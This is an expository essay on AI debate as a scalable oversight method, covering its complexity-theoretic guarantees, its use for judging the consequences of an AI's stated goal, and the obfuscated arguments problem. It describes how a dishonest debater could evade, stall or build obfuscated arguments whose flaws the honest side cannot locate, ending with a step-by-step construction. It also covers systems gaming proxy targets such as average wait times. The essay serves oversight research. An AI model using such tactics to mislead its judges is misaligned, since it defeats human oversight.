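# AI debate and the consequences of an AI's stated goals: complexity-theoretic guarantees and obfuscated arguments

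## Stated goals, hidden consequences and the idea of AI debate

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means giving AI systems accurate feedback on tasks too long or difficult for a person to evaluate unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a human judge, and the judge's verdict is the reward used to train both systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the method. Theorists have since used computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to prove that under certain assumptions a weak judge can reach correct verdicts on questions far beyond the judge's own ability.

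The worked examples in this literature mostly concern finished work, such as a software change, a contract or a review of scientific studies. A debate could also address the earlier question of what an AI system is trying to do. Here a *stated goal* is a sentence, assumed to be honest, in which an AI system says what it is trying to achieve. A *goal implication* is a claim about what would happen if a capable system pursued that goal.

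### A goal that sounds harmless

Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its hospitals, and the system truthfully states that its goal is to make the average patient's wait as short as possible. Most residents would be glad to hear this.

An average is a total divided by a count, so the system can lower it by changing either. Suppose ten people come to an emergency department. Nine wait 30 minutes each, and the tenth, who has a complicated complaint, waits ten hours. The average is 87 minutes. Adding a doctor to the shift would lower it somewhat. The system could lower it to 30 minutes at no cost by sending the tenth patient home at the door, or by moving them to an "observation" category whose hours don't count as waiting. Neither change conflicts with the stated goal, though neither gets anyone seen by a doctor sooner.

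Hospitals run by people have done similar things. In 2009 the New Zealand government set a target that 95% of emergency patients should be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied records from four hospitals and found that staff at all of them stopped the clock while patients were still in the department and moved patients who were about to breach the limit into short-stay units. Without clock-stopping, about a tenth of patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes should have had a stay of exactly 360, but at one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011. The target also brought real improvements, and the gaming grew after the hospitals had achieved them. Under a similar English target, some hospitals kept arriving patients in ambulances so that the clock would not start.

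England also had an eight-minute target for ambulances answering the most urgent calls. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* records an allegation that some services concentrated their vehicles in towns, where they could meet the target, at the expense of rural patients. Its authors doubt that the people who framed the policy would have found this acceptable. The case involves managers under outside pressure, so it doesn't prove that an AI system would behave the same way. But it makes it hard to believe that the consequences of a short sentence about waiting times are obvious from reading it.

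### Why honesty does not settle the matter

Even when an AI states its goal honestly, the reader has to work out what pursuing that goal would do to the world, and may lack the knowledge or the time.

Legislators have missed the consequences of laws even with the full text in front of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, uses the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by writing a few key phrases into laws. The people who sponsored and voted for those laws did not know how much power they were giving him. The podcast 99% Invisible describes one such bill, drawing on *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's biography of Moses. In the 1920s Moses drafted the law for a state parks body that he expected to run. The bill tied the word "appropriation" to section 59 of the conservation law, a provision dating back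 to 1884 that had been unused for thirty years. It allowed a state official to walk onto private land, take it for the state, and leave the owner to ask for compensation afterwards. Legislators thought "appropriation" meant setting aside money. Another clause required the consent of the local authorities before the parks commission could use municipal land. Legislators thought this meant the towns of Long Island, but much of the land belonged to New York City, which was happy to agree.

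Unlike the hospital system, Moses meant to mislead, but the legislators' mistake did not depend on his motive. If an innocent drafter had copied the same phrases from an old statute, the bill would have conferred the same powers. As a remedy, the post proposes involving an equally competent "anti-Robert Moses" in the drafting. This rival would only have needed to tell the legislators to look up section 59, which any of them could have done.

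In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano made this a general aim for AI systems. If a model recommends a plan because it believes the plan will have particular consequences, it should also tell people what those consequences are. They were concerned with harm from misalignment, where a system's aims differ from people's, rather than harm from incompetence. In the cases they feared, the model knows what a dangerous action will lead to and knows that people would object. A supervisor who also knew this could foresee the harm and train the model not to make such plans. But when nobody can check the model's answers, training tends to reward whatever sounds plausible to the supervisor.

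The aim covers only what the model knows. Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, that debate will not save a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are. This restricts what debate can reveal about stated goals. If the hospital system already intends to turn patients away, it has knowledge to draw out, but if it will only think of doing so next year, after an upgrade, it may have nothing yet to disclose. Many claims about what a goal implies concern this kind of future behaviour.

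### How a debate runs

In the simplest version, from Irving and colleagues, both debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps after being told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each trains to maximise its chance of winning. A *debate protocol* is the set of rules for how the debaters exchange claims and how the judge scores them.

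The statements narrow the dispute. Suppose the question is whether a system with this goal would turn away patients who need care in the invented city. Alice, the first debater, answers no. Bob answers yes, claiming that the average covers only registered patients, so leaving slow cases unregistered would lower it. Alice replies that hospital rules require staff to register everyone who comes in. Bob responds that the rules exempt anyone a nurse redirects to a telephone advice line. The judge can now check Bob's claim by reading one clause of the rules, without understanding anything about hospital scheduling.

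That clause would settle whether the loophole exists, but whether the system would use it is a prediction that no rulebook can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the dispute narrows more cleanly. One debater has written a large software change and the other reviews it. The reviewer alleges that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer then says that the version in use differs from the one documented. The judge ends the debate by looking up the version.

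A debate like this follows a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible points and counterpoints. That line is evidence about the whole tree because an opponent who wants to win will attack the weakest branch. The inference fails if the opponent is weak, and Barnes warned in the same interview that one transcript shows little unless the losing side was raising the relevant criticisms. The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical matter that could differ from one setting to another. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, are more sceptical. They object that debate needs properly incentivised debaters of equal computational ability, one of whom is truthful, and they find the need for a truthful debater particularly worrying.

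The verdict matters mainly as a training signal. Over many debates, honest answers should win more often, and the models should learn to give them. People need not judge every debate, since another model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, the user can take the answer without running the debate.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

To prove anything about debate, theorists have to replace the human judge with a mathematical object. They use a *human-judgement oracle*, a black box that answers one small question at a time. Formally, it is a function 𝒪 that takes a question encoded as a string of bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates it with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Much of the review follows written instructions, but the oracle answers whether a study has "clear" methodological flaws. In the hospital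 case, it also answers whether sending a particular patient to the advice line amounts to refusing care. The debaters may query the oracle too. Their queries represent predictions of what a person would say, so only the judge's queries use up human time.

The black box is also the technical reason for having an opponent. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that well-known theorems about a weak checker verifying a single powerful prover become false once the computation includes a black box. Competition between two provers restores efficient checking. Chen and colleagues explain intuitively why the theorems fail. If a result depends on every one of a great many oracle answers, a checker with only one prover has to verify them all. They also show that one prover can be enough when the result would survive a small fraction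 of wrong answers.

A good protocol has *completeness*, meaning that a debater defending a correct answer can win, and *soundness*, meaning that an honest opponent can beat a debater defending a wrong one. In the 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. If yes is correct, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. If no is correct, an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of convincing the judge to at most *s*, whatever she does. The definition requires *c* > ½ > *s*, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. When Alice claims that the hospital system would harm nobody, soundness makes the city less likely to believe her if she is wrong, and completeness makes it less likely to reject a harmless system.

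A *decomposition* splits a claim *x* into subclaims *y*₁, …, *y*_q, with a rule for determining whether *x* is true from which subclaims are true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, assume that everyone agrees on the rule at the start and that people can easily verify that it works. The rule might be that *x* holds if every subclaim holds, or if a majority do. For example, "No hospital in the city refuses urgent cases" splits into one subclaim per hospital, all of which must be true. In a *recursive debate*, a claim is split, one subclaim is picked and split in turn, and this continues until a human can judge the remaining subclaim. Theorists encountered the *obfuscated argument* in recursive debate. Both debaters know such an argument is flawed, but neither can feasibly locate the flaw.

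A *witness* is a proposed solution or piece of evidence that lets someone check an answer. If the question is whether the hospitals can meet all their staffing rules, a rota that meets them is a witness. If the question is whether a goal leads to harm, a witness might be a specific harm and the steps leading to it.

Four classes of yes-or-no question recur in the theorems. In their definitions, "polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual stand-in for "feasible".

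- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, such as whether last month's average wait exceeded an hour.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a witness that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as with the rota.
- MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and may err with probability below one third, as when someone tests a rota against simulated arrivals.
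- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, such as who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play.

Irving and colleagues proved that debaters with unlimited computing power can help a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that if the debaters are also limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, a class contained in PSPACE.

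The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues describes NP- and MA-type problems as arguably the most important for safety, because they fit an AI system that proposes a plan and then argues that carrying it out will have the desired outcome. The plan is the witness in these problems, but the hospital system has supplied only a goal. It might shorten the average wait by improving rotas, setting up an advice line, locking a door or doing something nobody has thought of, so there is no single document to check when it promises that its methods won't hurt anyone. The theorems also rely on an oracle that can answer each small question and, where they use recursion, on a rule for decomposing the problem that everyone accepts. The later theorems need an honest debater who can win with feasible effort. Which of these assumptions still hold when the claim under debate is a goal implication?

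## The original guarantee, and goal questions put in its terms

Irving and colleagues proved the first theorem about debate by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question and the transcript and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. They showed that for any problem in PSPACE, there is an H for which a debate of polynomial length ends with the right answer, provided both sides play optimally.

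### Why the right answer wins

Without a debate, the judge can settle only the problems it can solve alone, which are those in P. If Alice may make one statement *x*, the judge can settle whether there is an *x* that H accepts. Questions of this form make up NP, with *x* as the witness. If Bob may then reply with *y*, the question becomes whether there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H accepts. Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every reply, and questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" and takes the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

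A textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as a statement of this kind with polynomially many alternating moves. Under best play, the debater who is right about the statement wins. If it is true, Alice has a first move that keeps the rest true whatever Bob replies, and she has another such move after each reply, until H reads the transcript and accepts. If it is false, then whatever Alice opens with, Bob has a reply that keeps the rest false.

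This short game can check a very long computation. Suppose the city has a deterministic simulation of its hospitals, and the full state of the simulation fits on a page. Alice claims that after about a billion steps nobody has been refused care. She writes down the final state and the state at the halfway point. If her final state is wrong, at least one of the two halves contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then writes down the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check using the simulation's rule for one step. Alice's midpoints are the "there is" moves, and Bob's choices of half are the "for all" moves.

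This form of debate can decide the problems in PSPACE and no others. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out that backtracking search could solve the whole game using only as much memory as the transcript takes up.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem. It allows a different H for each problem, whereas a city has to use the officials it has. It also guarantees a correct answer only if the players are optimal. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post that ranks oversight methods by the problems they can handle, explains that a judge can trust the answer if it knows the players are optimal, but may not be able to verify the answer itself.

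Hospital arrivals are random, which causes a further difficulty. In a noisy simulation, Alice could choose the noise. She could make the emergency department unusually quiet every day of the year, so that each day is plausible but the year as a whole is almost impossible. Irving and colleagues noted that fixing the random numbers as part of the question makes the simulation deterministic again, so the theorem holds. They doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially in a chaotic environment.

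### Cross-examination

The halving game requires Alice to write down a whole state in each round. A full record of the city's hospitals would be too long for a judge to read, so she would have to describe it loosely. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in debates between people about physics puzzles. In a puzzle about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the opponent disputed the increase, and the ice and air together if the opponent disputed the spill. The honest debater struggled to expose the switch in the few words allowed.

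Their remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know which step has since come under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. A dishonest debater must either commit to one meaning, which exposes the false step, or risk contradicting itself.

In the halving game, Bob can ask copies of Alice, taken from the start of the debate, for single bits of the state at any given time. If the answers describe one consistent record, Bob finds the faulty step in it and the judge reads only the few bits involved. If they conflict, Bob shows the judge the conflict. Barnes and colleagues report that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), where the witness for a "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For a stated goal,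 such a witness could be a complete rulebook for how the hospital system responds to every possible combination of patients.

Older work on interactive proofs makes the result less surprising. According to *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015), a judge who questions several cooperating provers can check exactly the problems in NEXP, but only if the provers cannot see one another's messages. If they can see everything, the judge can check no more than with a single prover. For competing provers, *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) reports that Feige and Kilian showed that a judge can check exactly the problems in EXP, those an algorithm can solve in exponential time, when the provers have private information and perfect memory. It also reports that Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor showed that when the provers forget, the judge can check a class of problems that contains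 all of NEXP. In a debate, the judge can make a debater forget by questioning an earlier copy of it.

It is less clear that such a game would train well. Barnes and colleagues suspected that it has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would want to change its own. A debater would want to give answers that its other copies can match but that its opponent, also a copy, cannot predict. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists bringing cross-examination back into the newer protocols as an open problem.

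### How much the judge has to read

A theorem can show which questions a judge can settle without showing how much work the judge must do. To measure that work, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict.

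Suppose a circuit of *s* logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If Bob disagrees with her answer, he points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address of that gate, which takes log(*s*) bits with logarithms in base two, and then three more bits: the gate's output and its two inputs. So log(*s*) + 3 bits are enough. (The paper calls this cross-examination too, although it involves no copies.)

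The judge must also read a minimum number of bits. Each bit it reads can determine which of two positions it reads next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions over all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must therefore read at least about log *n* bits. Letting the judge use random numbers barely lowers this minimum. With an error rate of at most one third, it must still read at least log *n* − 3 bits.

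The circuit trick also works on the judge. In the 2018 theorem, H is a polynomial-time algorithm, so a circuit of polynomial size can compute its verdict. Alice writes out H's working, and Bob challenges one gate. This gives the main theorem of the 2026 paper, that a judge reading on the order of log *n* bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. That class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the question.

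A million-bit input needs at least 20 queries when the answer depends on every bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 are enough however complex the problem, but their own upper bound grows slightly with the size of the circuit, reaching 43 for a trillion gates.

Both figures are counts of bits, and reading a bit is much less work than deciding whether sending a patient to an advice line amounts to refusing care. The paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the total. Only the judge saves work, since Alice must still write down a trillion gate values and Bob must still find the wrong one.

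### Harmful and safe goals as moves in a game

For a goal implication to fit this framework, the judge must be able to check three things about a plan *p*: whether the system could find *p*, whether *p* scores at least *t* on the stated goal, and whether people would reject the outcome. "The goal is harmful" then means that some plan meets all three conditions, and "the goal is safe" means that no plan does.

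Suppose for now that plans are short enough to write down and that the checks take polynomial time. The claims then fall into the following classes. coNP and Π₂P contain the negations of the questions in NP and Σ₂P, respectively.

| Claim about the stated goal | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Some plan scores well and has an outcome people would reject | there is *p* | NP |
| No such plan exists | for all *p* | coNP |
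| Some plan that people would reject scores at least as well as every other plan | there is *p*, for all *p′* | Σ₂P |
| Some other plan beats every plan that people would reject | for all *p*, there is *p′* | Π₂P |
| The system can bring about a rejected outcome whatever its managers do in reply, over many rounds | there is, for all, there is, … | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains all of these classes, so the 2018 theorem covers every row. In the first row, Alice names a plan and the judge checks it. In the second, Bob makes the only move, and Alice wins if he cannot name a plan that passes all three checks. The two claims are equally easy to settle when the debaters have unlimited time, but the second is much harder to defend when their time is limited.

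The first claim is true of almost any goal. Suppose a plan cuts the average wait by hiring two doctors, but also includes selling every patient's medical records. The wait is just as short and people would certainly reject the outcome, so this plan makes the goal "harmful" unless the check on what the system could find rules it out. But the sale has nothing to do with waiting times, and adding it to a plan for reducing infections or mending the roof would make those goals "harmful" too.

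Requiring that no other plan scores better makes the claim more informative, because Bob can now answer a bad plan with a better one. In the example of the ten emergency patients, Alice proposes sending the tenth one home, for an average wait of 30 minutes. Bob replies that the hospital could hire another nurse instead. If this would cut the nine short waits to 20 minutes and the long one to five hours, the average would be 48 minutes, and Bob's reply would fail. He would do better to propose both hiring the nurse and sending the tenth patient home, for an average of 20 minutes.

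Bob wins the debate with that reply because his plan scores better than Alice's. But residents would reject his plan for the same reason as hers, so if no plan scores higher, Alice was right that the best-scoring plan is a bad one. She lost because she opened with the second-best bad plan. The theorem rules out this mistake by assuming optimal play, under which she would have opened with the combined plan, but real debaters could easily make it.

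The extra requirement doesn't entirely rule out selling the medical records, because selling them leaves the average wait unchanged. If the best plan includes hiring doctors, then the same plan plus selling the records ties with it. One could ask instead whether people would reject *every* top-scoring plan. The claim that they would also has two moves: for every plan, either people would reject it or some other plan beats it. One could also ask which of the tied plans the system would choose. The stated goal doesn't determine this, because the choice depends on how the system searches and what other goals it has.

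A system might also settle for a good plan rather than the best one. The useful question may then be what share of the high-scoring plans people would reject. This is a counting problem, and Irving and colleagues show how to debate one, using the example of counting the primes up to a given size. Alice states the total for the whole range and for each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They keep splitting the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For plans, Alice would state how many high-scoring ones people would reject, and the judge would end up examining one plan.

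### If the world were a fully specified model

The table assumes short plans, but real plans can be very long. Automated planning offers a way to study them. In STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, a world is a list of conditions, each true or false, such as "patient ten is registered". An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. A planning problem gives the starting conditions, the available actions and the conditions to reach.

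A description with only forty conditions allows about a trillion states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through an exponential number of them. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it belongs to PSPACE and is as hard as any problem in it. This holds even when each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) establishes the same result for a family of planning languages, so the difficulty does not depend on the details of STRIPS.

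The proof that planning lies within PSPACE uses the same halving as the debate game. To check whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another, an algorithm tries every possible midpoint and repeats the check on each half. This takes an extremely long time, but the algorithm needs to store only about log *N* states at once. In a debate, Alice would name the right midpoint, so there would be no need to try them all.

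Harmful goals fit this framework if we add a condition, "someone who needed care was refused", that becomes true when this happens and stays true. The goal is harmful if some plan reaches both the target for waiting times and this condition. Deciding whether such a plan exists is an ordinary planning problem, so it is in PSPACE. Reversing the algorithm's answer decides whether the goal is safe, so that question is in PSPACE too.

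Asking for the best plan adds less difficulty here than it did with short plans. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan of at most *k* steps exists is also PSPACE-complete in general. For scores other than length, an algorithm can test one target score after another, reusing the same memory, until it finds the best achievable one. It can then check whether a bad plan reaches that score. If the world really is a fully specified model of this kind, the 2018 theorem covers goal claims with or without the requirement that no other plan scores better.

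This works only if the model is very complete. Bylander assumed that the starting state is fully known and that each action's effects are certain. A hospital system would know neither how ill each arriving patient is nor exactly what each treatment will do. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* shows that when planners have only probabilistic information about the state of the world and no fixed deadline, no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Neither more computing power nor debate within PSPACE or NEXP can therefore settle the general question.

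However, the exact wording of the question matters. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) notes that in one common model of planning under partial observation, an algorithm *can* decide whether some policy is able to reach a goal state. A deadline also helps, because a system with finitely many possible actions and observations has only finitely many plans for a set number of steps, and an algorithm can in principle examine them all.

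### Whether harm is undecidable

According to a well-known argument, no such effort can succeed for a sufficiently capable machine. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) imagine a procedure that takes any program and any input and reports whether running the program on that input will harm humans. They show that this procedure cannot exist.

For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T and then carries out some harmful act. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops. A perfect harm-checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops. Determining this is the halting problem, which Turing and Church proved no algorithm can solve.

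The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single checker that works for every possible program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, accepts the proof "but only for arbitrary programs". Many individual programs are easy to verify, and a developer can choose to build one of those.

The argument does not apply to questions with a time limit. Whether the new program will cause harm within a million steps is decidable, because one can simulate it for a million steps and check. The city could similarly ask whether, according to a given model, the hospital system will cause anyone to be refused care within five years. It would learn nothing about the sixth year, so the choice of deadline matters. If the model is deterministic and has a finite number of states, the question is decidable even without a deadline, because the simulation must eventually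 repeat itself. Answering it may still take an extremely large amount of computation.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They argued that such restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence, because it would take the state of the world as input and people would want to use it against epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that anyone could write down a complete model of the world, but it does not make a bounded question about a given model undecidable.

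### Debaters with unlimited computation

Even with a complete model of its hospitals, a five-year deadline and a judge who never makes a mistake, the city could not rely on the 2018 theorem, because it would not have the debaters the theorem requires. The theorem assumes that debaters can find the best move among exponentially many, and the results on NEXP and on query complexity make the same assumption.

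Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They thought the results showed that the quality of human supervision need not be what limits an AI system. Barnes and colleagues later called the assumption of unbounded debaters clearly unrealistic.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, invoke the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a standard model of computation, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If the thesis is right, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP, let alone those of PSPACE-hard problems. They suggest that when a system such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold appears to do so, it has probably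 learned something about the cases that nature tends to produce. They also stress that proving a winning strategy exists does not show that training will find it.

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued from similar premises that if nobody can build the optimal players, arguments about optimal play don't establish the safety of the systems people do build. Another commenter replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, just as engineers have more trust in a learning algorithm that provably converges under ideal conditions. That is a fair reason to study debate, but it gives much less reason to believe a particular debate's verdict about a particular goal.

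A dishonest debater chooses the argument and can steer it towards the cases its opponent finds hardest, so learning the typical cases may not be enough, even if it would be for questions that arrived at random. In a model with a few hundred yes-or-no conditions, a plan can have more steps than any computer will ever execute. When Alice writes down a false midpoint, the theorem assumes a Bob who can work out the true state and attack the half that is wrong. A real Bob may be quite sure that her conclusion is false and still have no feasible way to tell which half to attack.

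## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that neither debater can locate

If Alice's conclusion is false but Bob can't tell which part of her case to attack, she may win anyway. In December 2020, after testing debate with human players, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and the argument for it meets three conditions:

- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
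- The argument is so large that a naive search through it is unlikely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The honest debater must also be unable to show the judge that if their own argument had a flaw, an opponent would have found it.

Irving and others had already pointed out that optimal play might be beyond real debaters. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations, and that the result looked much like honest play. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this problem the primary way debate could fail to give the answers a full examination of the argument would give. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an honest opponent facing an obfuscated argument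 can do no better than guess at random.

### Tactics that better rules can stop

When a debater tells an ordinary lie, the opponent knows which statement is false and only needs a way to make the judge look at it. Many of the early human debates failed because the rules gave the opponent no way to do this, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules as they met each tactic.

- **Evasion.** Asked whether an iceberg of uneven density would behave the same way, one dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. The researchers made both sides state explicit claims and objections, and devoted each new round to one of the disputes.
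- **Misleading implications.** A set of true claims can suggest a false conclusion. A debater may now challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion, as well as the claims themselves.
- **Ambiguity.** Cross-examining an earlier copy of a debater exposes shifts between two meanings of a phrase.
- **Unclear truth.** Some statements are neither plainly true nor plainly false, so the judge decides which of two answers is better.
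- **Stalling.** A debater can keep returning to the same pointless question. Choosing where the debate goes next now costs part of the debater's score. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater recovers the cost on reaching a real mistake, while a dishonest one attacking a sound argument just keeps paying.
- **Overconfidence.** If one debater puts a claim at 99.99% and the other correctly puts it at 98%, the first will look better 98% of the time. A scoring rule that punishes confident errors heavily removes this advantage.

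These rules help a debater who knows where the flaw is show it to the judge. With an obfuscated argument, Bob could use them to gain the right to choose the next branch and still have no idea which one to choose.

### A composite number with unknown factors

For example, it is possible to prove that a whole number is composite (has factors other than one and itself) rather than prime without finding any of those factors. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*n*−1) by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 must be composite, but the calculation does not reveal the factors 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable relative of this check, works quickly even on numbers hundreds of digits long. Nobody knows a comparably fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

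Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how Alice could exploit the gap. She takes the product of two huge secret primes and claims that it is prime. To support this, she divides the numbers between one and the product into *q* intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false. When Bob picks an interval, she divides it into *q* smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that she is wrong. But to pick an interval that contains a factor every time, Bob would have to find a factor, which neither of them can do.

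Bob might try to win by presenting the test itself, with a proof that it works. Alice can reply that his proof contains a mistake she can't locate, which is the same claim Bob makes about her argument.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat a real debate. The proof behind a primality test is fairly short, and mistakes in it should be much easier to find than factors of a huge number. Bob could explain this to the judge, who would take Alice's failure to find a mistake as evidence that there isn't one. The researchers worried more about subjects in which the two arguments look alike. They noted that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

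### The physics debates

The human experiments began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. People who understood physics well played the AI debaters, and people who knew much less acted as judges. Barnes and colleagues took most of their questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems are short and confusing but need little mathematics. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted questions that the debaters could answer reliably and that attentive judges often got wrong.

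The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. The early free-form debates did not work reliably even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Under the later rules, each debater supported a position with two to four claims, totaling no more than 250 characters. Judges recruited online were often inattentive, so the team introduced a screening test. To pass, a candidate had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

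Barnes ran into a version of the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the two jets had to travel equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. She was fairly certain that this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she could not say which step was wrong.

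The team then deliberately built false arguments of this kind. They drew each one as a tree, in which the answers to several smaller questions together support the answer to a larger one. Barnes and Christiano published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and reported that they could apparently build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. At the early forks of each tree, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to check every node.

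Honest arguments were also large. The researchers drew two of them and had expanded less than half of each when they reached about 30 nodes. At the ends of the branches, where a judge would have to decide, the debaters hardly disagreed. In the largest disagreement, one debater put a claim at about 100% and another put it at 96%.

A debater who believes that exactly one of 25 steps is false, without knowing which, should put each step at 96%. The gap is therefore about what one would expect from a debater who doubts the argument as a whole but can't fault any particular step. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a step, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. Under their scoring rule, for example, an honest debater who says 99.9% scores better than an opponent who says 96% only when the judge is at least 98.9% sure that the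 step is true.

An argument that fails if any step fails can be doubtful even when a judge is 99% sure of each step. If an argument tree has 30 nodes when less than half of it is drawn, the complete tree will have more than 60. If mistakes are independent, a judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 steps should be only about 55% sure that all of them are right.

These experiments are suggestive but not conclusive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work. That fairly describes the pipe debate, but the researchers constructed the published trees themselves. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can obfuscate arguments in general. The team had written a number of such arguments, looked them over and found them convincing, but had not systematically given the trees to other physicists to see whether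 a fresh expert could find the flaw.

### How to build one

Still, the method for constructing these arguments is simple enough that the worry is plausible. To defend an answer, Alice looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer. She asserts the subclaim and argues that her answer follows from it, then defends both claims in the same way. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has accumulated so many false assumptions that she can argue for almost anything.

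In formal logic the method works perfectly. Suppose *F* is false and Alice has to defend it. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. *A* implies *F*.

"*A* implies *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false here, the implication is false if *A* is true and true if *A* is false. So exactly one of the two claims, *A* or "*A* implies *F*", is false, and nobody can identify which one more reliably than by guessing at random.

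If Bob attacks the first claim, Alice picks another even-odds statement *B*. She now claims that *B* implies *A*, and that "*B* implies *A*" implies *A*. Both claims are true if *A* is true, but if *A* is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on *B*. She can defend her second original claim in the same way, using a third statement *C*. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

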